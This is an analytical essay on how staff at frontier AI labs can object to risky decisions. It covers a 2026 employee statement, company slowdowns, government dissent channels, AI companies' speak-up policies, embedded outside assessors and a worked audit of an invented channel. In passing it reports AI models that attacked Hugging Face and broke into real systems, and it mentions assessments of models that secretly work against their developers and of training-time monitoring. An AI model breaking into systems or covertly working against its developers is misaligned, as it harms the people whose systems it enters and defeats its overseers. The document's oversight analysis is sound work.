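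Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, criticised the wording as "softpedaling". He thought phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers imagine ordinary security problems when many signatories had human extinction in mind. Thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories. Both are probably right, since a statement that a chief executive can sign helps persuade a government that the industry is worried but does much less to change the chief executive's mind.

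### What the companies did next

AI companies slowed some of their work in the months around the statement, but the reasons they gave suggest that the signatories were not responsible.

| Date in 2026 | What the company did | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| June | OpenAI called for an international body able to slow frontier development | Safety work and society need time to keep up |
| July, just after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research clusters for work that could execute code or reach the internet | The attack |
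| 28 July | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" | Agreement with its request |
| 7 August | OpenAI slowed development of Astra | Possible "critical" hacking ability, for which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards |
| 18 August | OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training, with its largest planned run still on hold | The attack and Astra's test results |
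| 12 September | Altman promised outside evaluators more access | Concerns about safety after the summer's incidents |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's behaviour in tests |
| By December | Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models | Safety and security needed time to keep up |

The June proposal came about seven weeks before the statement. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* describes a memo in which Altman and Pachocki said the world should be able to slow frontier development "when needed", after a similar call from Anthropic. Employees who asked for tools to do this were asking for something both companies already supported.

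The attack had also forced OpenAI to pause training before anyone could sign the statement, according to Altman. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported his comments to interviewers two days after the statement. OpenAI's safety framework then required it to slow work on Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is one of the few public examples of a company delaying a model because it reached a threshold in its safety framework.

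OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest account of the slowdown. The company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for release. It also required stronger barriers between the models and the internet. For models above a certain level, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning that involves tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. The post does not mention the employees' statement.

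Across companies, the slowdowns fit the incidents better than the signatures, although a company might leave out the influence of its staff because admitting it could encourage them to ask for more. Anthropic had about three times OpenAI's share of signatories, including its chief executive, yet OpenAI, whose models had attacked Hugging Face, announced the larger slowdown that summer. Anthropic also paused some evaluations that summer, according to Huamani, after finding that its own models had broken into real systems.

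The statement probably had more effect on how companies talked. OpenAI put Wang's word in the title of its August post, and Amodei later used it in the title of his essays on the subject. "Pacing" is easier for an executive to accept than "pausing", because it suggests that the work will continue. A shared word and a public list of allies may also have made it easier for staff to argue for the later pauses, but there is no public evidence of this. The statement made its request to the US government, and the White House accord that followed in September concerned companies' internal controls, audits and boards. The international effort the signatories wanted would be different and more difficult.

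Two signatories had left their companies within about ten weeks. Coxon resigned, and OpenAI dismissed Wang. OpenAI probably did not dismiss her for signing alone, because its chief research officer and its head of safety had signed too.

### When acting together has worked

In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan examine about a decade of collective action over AI. They divide the handling of a harm at work into three steps: someone identifies it, someone with authority decides whether it counts as a harm and what to do about it, and the organisation responds. Workers who protest are often claiming a say in the second step. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found three grounds for that claim. Some workers are subject to the system themselves, such as drivers whose pay is set by an algorithm. Others want control over how their work is used, as the Google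 employees who opposed Project Maven did. A third group knows the system well enough to see dangers that managers miss.

Safety researchers at frontier labs rely mostly on their knowledge to support their objections. This gives them a strong claim when they dispute a test result, but a weaker one when they dispute whether the world should take a risk, because knowing how a model works does not entitle anyone to make that choice for everybody else. The Pacing signatories avoided this difficulty by asking a government to act.

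Employees who asked their company to stop work they objected to have had mixed results. Google gave up the Maven contract in 2018. About 1,400 of its employees then signed a letter protesting against Dragonfly, a planned censored search engine for China, and the company told the Senate in 2019 that it had ended the project. Members of Google's privacy team had also objected to Dragonfly, and politicians had criticised it, so the letter was one of several pressures. In 2019 Microsoft employees demanded that the company cancel a $480 million contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. Satya Nadella refused, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from the institutions of elected governments. Amazon employees asked the company in 2018 to stop selling facial recognition to the police. It paused police use only in June 2020, during the protests that followed the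 murder of George Floyd.

These cases are famous, so they cannot be used to estimate how often objections succeed. They do suggest that staff succeed more often when they object to something the company can give up without changing its main business. Google could easily give up Maven, but a frontier lab cannot easily give up its next model, though it can delay one.

The most powerful collective action at an AI company sought to reinstate a chief executive rather than to raise an objection about risk. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors who had dismissed Altman resigned. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the threat was believable. Within five days Altman was back and most of those directors were gone. In Hirschman's terms, the employees used voice backed by the threat of exit, and they defeated a board with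 full legal authority over the company. Many signatories also held equity that would have lost much of its value if OpenAI had collapsed, so they had financial reasons to sign as well as loyalty to Altman.

No group of employees has publicly made a comparable threat to delay a dangerous model. Such a threat would be harder to organise, because a delay might cost the participants money, and colleagues who disagreed could take over their work. But it might work with fewer than 700 people. If 30 researchers with scarce skills told a lab that they would not work on a particular model until it passed a particular test, the executives would have to answer a specific demand and would know what they had to do to keep those researchers.

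## Building a dissent channel and checking that it works

A dissent channel is a formal process that lets an employee contest a decision and requires the organization to answer. Few employees are hard enough to replace that they can get an answer by threatening to stop work, and even they cannot do so before every launch. AI companies have little experience running dissent channels, but some American government agencies have run them for decades.

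### Nuclear inspectors, shuttle engineers and diplomats

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has had a procedure for "differing professional opinions" since 1980. It expects an employee who disagrees with a decision to talk to her supervisor first. If that fails, the formal procedure has six steps:

1. She fills in a form that describes the agency's position, her own, and what could happen if she is right.
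2. The official who manages the procedure checks that the matter belongs there and passes it to the director of the office concerned.
3. The director appoints a panel, usually of three people who did not work on the decision. She can nominate candidates for one of the seats.
4. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with her, investigates, and sends the director a report.
5. The director decides and gives her a written answer.
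6. If she still disagrees, she can appeal to the agency's most senior staff official or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

The agreed summary makes it harder to reframe the objection, because the panel has to answer a version that she has accepted.

Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that nearby earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should close until its operator had shown it could withstand the shaking. A panel disagreed, the director accepted the panel's conclusion, and Peck's appeal failed in September 2014. The NRC investigated his objection properly, but this took more than a year and the plant kept running throughout. If he had been right and an earthquake had struck during that time, the procedure would have protected nobody.

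The NRC employs roughly 3,000 people but receives only a handful of these opinions in a typical year. Supervisors may resolve most disagreements informally, but the NRC's own research suggests that fear plays a part. In a 2018 internal study of reprisals and the "chilling effect" (the fear that stops others from speaking), some employees said they believed managers had punished them for disagreeing, for example by giving them worse appraisals or excluding them from work activities. These were their own accounts, and a bad appraisal can have other causes. Still, the NRC already banned retaliation, so a ban is evidently not enough to make people feel safe.

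NASA changed its procedures after the shuttle Columbia broke apart in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. The investigators found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, as they had before the Challenger launch. The investigators recommended a separate engineering authority with its own budget. It would control the technical requirements and any exceptions to them, and would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

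NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. Their staff work alongside each project, but the project manager does not control their funding. Anyone on the team can formally dissent from a decision. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on and their reasons for disagreeing, and take the document to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. Meanwhile, the project can continue at its own risk.

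In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait for rescue on the International Space Station, so the danger was to the vehicle, not the crew. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely, though one safe flight does not prove that Griffin was right. The objectors had been able to put their case to him directly, and everyone knew who had decided and why.

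The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for staff who disagreed with foreign policy. Messages go to the department's policy planning staff, who pass them to the Secretary of State and other senior officials. The department's rules required an acknowledgement within two working days and a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days, and they prohibited reprisals.

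On 13 July 2021 about two dozen diplomats at the American embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after US troops left, and to urge a faster evacuation. Kabul fell on 15 August. Under the normal timetable, a reply on 24 August would still have been prompt. The Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, later said he had read the message, replied to it and taken it into account. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much difference it made, because the department keeps such messages confidential.

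Promises of protection have not always held there either. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, sent one of the first dissent messages, objecting to American silence over killings in what is now Bangladesh. The Nixon administration removed him from his post. In 2017 around 1,000 staff signed a dissent message against President Trump's travel ban, and the White House press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go". A remark like that can discourage future dissent even if no signatory is dismissed.

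### Choosing the rules

At the NRC, the director who answers an objection may run the office whose position the employee disputes. The argument for this is that the director understands the subject, can correct a mistake quickly, and will have to live with the result, whereas outside reviewers lose nothing from an unnecessary delay. But an executive who has promised a launch date is a poor judge of an objection to the launch. A lab could give the decision to an executive with no launch target and, like the NRC, let the objector nominate one of the reviewers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes something similar for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that equals or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. The project's dissent channel would have to resolve concerns as well as record them.

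A deadline for answering an objection prevents a company from absorbing it by investigating until after the launch. It can also produce hasty answers, especially when a reviewer needs to run new tests. A fixed number of days suits few cases, since 30 days is too long for a launch next Tuesday and may be too short for a complicated question about training. It makes more sense to require an answer before the step the employee objects to. If the answer isn't ready, a named executive has to postpone the step or sign a statement that the company is going ahead with the objection unresolved.

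Urgent warnings need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence reports. In its first year, it cut the time these reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 account, CRITIC delivered each message to all its recipients simultaneously. A lab could likewise send a serious safety objection to the manager, the safety team and a board member at once, so no single person could hold it back.

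A written answer lets the objector find a mistaken assumption and take it to someone more senior, but it also takes work and carries legal risk. If each answer takes two days of a senior employee's time, 60 objections a year will take 120 working days, or about half of one person's year. Lawyers may also make the answers so cautious that they explain nothing. NASA's joint document is a good remedy for this, because the objector helps write it. For minor matters, a few sentences are enough if they address the objection and identify who decided.

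Anonymity matters most to people who could lose a visa or a career. But a reviewer can't ask an anonymous person what she saw, and in a team of six, colleagues may recognise her from the details. Anonymity can also make it easier to accuse someone unfairly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests offering the objector a surrogate who argues her case without revealing her name. The surrogate can pass questions back and forth, which a web form usually can't do. The surrogate must understand the technical point and have the objector's trust, so staff should probably have some say in choosing the surrogate.

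Giving employees the power to pause work is more controversial. NASA lets a project proceed while a dissent is under review, which is sensible for a design choice that engineers can reverse later. It is less sensible for a training run during which a model might break into other systems. Hastings-Woodhouse would let technical staff trigger an emergency pause. The cost depends on how often they are wrong and how long each pause lasts. Suppose 50 researchers can each stop a launch for two working days, and each does so without good reason once every five years. The lab then loses up to

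50 × 1/5 × 2 = 20 working days a year.

Requiring a second researcher to agree would prevent many of those pauses, but it would also hinder a researcher who is right but has no one else's support. A company might accept the 20 days for its most dangerous work and require a second signature for the rest.

An appeal to the board lets an objector reach people who don't report to the chief executive. But directors meet less often than executives, know less about the technology, and depend on executives for much of their information. They would be overwhelmed if every disagreement reached them, so an appeal is most useful for a few severe risks, with an outside expert to advise the directors. Hastings-Woodhouse would give the project's board binding authority over key decisions and fill it with people qualified to assess AI risk. Informal contact with directors is a weak substitute for a right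 of appeal. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues wrote that Mikita Balesni had talked to board members and top executives about his work with outside organisations. OpenAI still dismissed him, and he and the company dispute the reasons.

The hardest rule to enforce is the one protecting an objector from her own managers, because they can punish her with dull assignments as well as dismissal. A company could have someone outside the team approve her appraisal, any transfer and any dismissal for a year after she objects. Managers will complain that poor performers could file objections to protect themselves. Some might, but the rule only requires a manager to show the outsider the evidence for a poor rating. The employee should also see any accusation against her in writing. Korbak and colleagues mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say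 OpenAI never raised with them, so they had no chance to reply. Written notice would help an honest company too, since it might discover an error before dismissing someone.

### What AI companies promise

In a December 2025 study of twelve companies' safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues scored how well each framework supported a "speak-up culture". Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, and OpenAI scored 25%. They also report that eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower, which is inconsistent with these figures because five companies scored higher, leaving at most seven.

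Anthropic's framework offered anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. It was the only framework to promise not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that discouraged people from raising safety concerns in public. G42 promised to deal with anonymous reports promptly. The xAI framework protected reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI's framework referred to a whistleblower policy but did not promise protection from retaliation.

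A company with a low score may still have such a rule elsewhere. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024, prohibits retaliation, as does Google's general code of conduct. The study separately scored whether a company has people whose role is to challenge management's decisions, and this may be the most useful part of the study for an objector. OpenAI scored 50% because it has a Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic scored 25%. Based on these documents, Anthropic made it easier to report that someone had broken the rules, while OpenAI had more of a standing body to argue with executives about decisions that complied with the rules.

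No company scored above 50% for that kind of challenge, and most of the promises that earned high speak-up scores cover breaches of policy. None of the speak-up provisions Stelling and colleagues describe guarantees an answer by a set date to someone who objects to a launch that policy permits.

### Assessors with inside access

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside assessors work inside their companies. The argument is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. An assessor who can read internal records might also confirm an employee's objection when her managers doubt it.

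Anthropic gave METR, the non-profit that had examined OpenAI's records of that attack, what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, which it introduced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and their freedom to publish differ:

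| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how far AI is speeding up its research | Anthropic can redact non-public information. METR can disclose that it did so and whether this affected the findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Special rules apply to conversations with staff |
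| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings |

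Anthropic's terms for METR have become more generous. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic made no redactions. METR had much deeper access for its newer *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

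That is a legitimate reason, because publishing a method that speeds up AI research could make the race more dangerous. Readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust, but they at least know how much is missing, because METR had negotiated the right to tell them. METR also remained free to disagree, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An Anthropic employee who had made the same argument internally could now cite a public document by people who had seen confidential evidence.

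Employees at OpenAI have less freedom to approach the assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

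An employee's statements may not reach the public either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having a rumour published as fact. It also means an employee should tell the assessors where to find the evidence, such as the name of a test or the date of a log, rather than rely on her own account.

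Staff who saw colleagues lose their jobs after working with METR can talk to the assessors with much less fear of breaking an unwritten rule if they are on the list of approved contacts. Those who aren't on it would have to reveal themselves to the company to get a hearing, so an embedded assessor can't replace an anonymous channel.

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but he did not think it met Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. Goodfire's role looked to him a lot like contract work, and he cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Anthropic's criteria for an evaluator include holding no equity in the company it evaluates. A possible sale raises a related worry, since a company has some reason to please a potential buyer, although Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

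An objector's best protection may be the route by which disputes reach OpenAI's board. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and that Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the same committee. If an employee's objection is about the tests under review, directors may therefore learn of it from someone other than the executives who overruled her. Transluce will also publish what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment for the work, though OpenAI covers computing costs and decides on requests for more access.

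Transluce's six-week pilot was due to begin in early December and Apollo's will last four months, so neither had results to publish by the start of that month. A six-week pilot can examine a set of tests, but it will miss most of a year's launches. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate a problem.

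### Auditing an invented channel

Suppose a lab's employees raised 60 objections through its dissent channel in the past year. The lab reports that it has closed 48 of them, or 80%. An auditor compares the launch plans with what the lab released and finds that only 6 objections, or 10%, changed a decision before launch. Neither figure shows whether the channel works, because the auditor doesn't yet know how many of the objections should have changed a decision.

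The auditor therefore asks independent reviewers to read all 60. They conclude that 15 should have changed a decision. Of those 15, 4 did:

4 ÷ 15 ≈ 27%.

The auditor also sorts the objections by how they ended:

| What happened | Objections | Should have changed a decision |
|---|---|---|
| The decision changed before launch | 6 | 4 |
| Someone with authority overruled the objection and gave a reason | 16 | 3 |
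| The lab absorbed it, for example by referring it to a working group | 18 | 5 |
| The lab reframed it and answered a different question | 8 | 1 |
| Still open at launch | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 15 |

The first four rows make up the 48 closed objections. The closure rate counts a cancelled launch and a referral to a working group as equal successes. The lab could raise the rate to 100% by referring the 12 open objections to the same working group, without making any product safer. The rate is useful for finding a backlog, but it doesn't measure whether objections affect decisions.

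The 10% figure is misleading in another way. Even a perfect channel at this lab would have changed decisions in only 15 of 60 cases, or 25%. At a second lab with 60 objections, reviewers might find that 5 were sound and the lab had acted on all of them. Its rate of change would be only 8%, even though it had made no mistakes. A high rate could also be a bad sign, because a company that gave in to every objection would cancel many good products. At the first lab, the reviewers think 2 of the 6 changes were unnecessary.

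The lab can also use the table to decide what to fix. Of the 11 sound objections that failed, 6 were lost in another procedure or got an answer to a different question. For those, the lab needs someone with authority who must answer the objection itself. The lab should look more closely at why executives overruled 3 others, since a good procedure can still lead to a wrong decision. The 2 still open may only have needed an earlier deadline.

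The 27% depends heavily on the reviewers' judgement. They should see what the company knew when it made each decision, but not what happened after the launch, because people who know that a product caused harm tend to find the warning more convincing. Each reviewer should also judge the cases alone before the group discusses them. With the same 4 successes, the rate would be 33% if stricter reviewers had counted only 12 objections as sound, and 20% if more lenient reviewers had counted 20, so an audit should report the range from 20% to 33%.

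Fifteen cases is also a small number. If we treat the year's sound objections as a random sample of those the lab might receive, a standard 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 11% to 52%. A rise from 4 of 15 to 6 of 15 next year would therefore be weak evidence of improvement. The auditor will usually learn more from the individual cases than from the percentage.

### When hardly anyone objects

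The log contains only the objections people were willing to raise, so it can look the same for two very different teams. Suppose two teams of 50 people file two objections each in a year. In an anonymous survey, one person on the first team and 15 on the second say they kept quiet about a serious concern. The first team may have few problems, but people on the second are probably afraid to object or have learned that nobody acts on objections.

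Counting sound concerns that nobody raised also lowers the success rate. If interviews at the invented lab uncover 10 of them, the lab acted on 4 of 25 sound concerns, or 16%. Surveys can miss such concerns, because frightened employees may distrust a promise of anonymity and leave the question blank. A low response rate from one team is therefore worth investigating.

Another way to find unreported concerns is to work backwards from known failures. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for publishing cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. For each case, an auditor could ask whether anyone had noticed the risk beforehand and, if so, where they had reported it. If people often knew but filed nothing, the channel isn't reaching them. This method catches only the risks that came true, so it should supplement the survey.

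A rise in objections after a company improves its channel can be a good sign. Managers should not have a target for reducing the number of objections, since the easiest way to meet it is to discourage people from raising them. A target for closing objections has a similar flaw.

### The records to ask for

An auditor needs access to confidential files, and should ask for at least these:

- The complete log, including objections that people withdrew or settled informally, in the objector's original words. A summary by the manager may already have reframed the concern.
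- The plan for the product or training run on the day of each objection, and a record of what the company then did. Without both, nobody can tell whether a decision changed.
- The answer to each objection, with the date, the name of the person who decided, and the evidence they had. The auditor can then check whether the answer came before the launch and whether it addressed the question.
- Tests that the company repeated after promising a fix, as well as any promises that are past their deadline.
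- Every pause that staff requested, how long it lasted, and who ended it.
- Appeals to the board, including the papers that directors received. The objector should be able to confirm that those papers described her case fairly.
- Outside assessors' unredacted reports, their requests for access, and the company's reasons for each refusal or redaction.
- Anonymous survey results with response rates for each team, along with notes from exit interviews.
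- Appraisals, pay, transfers and departures for people who objected, from two years before the objection to two years after it, and the same records for colleagues in similar jobs. Unhappy employees may be more likely both to object and to leave, so a change in someone's ratings soon after an objection is more telling than a departure on its own.
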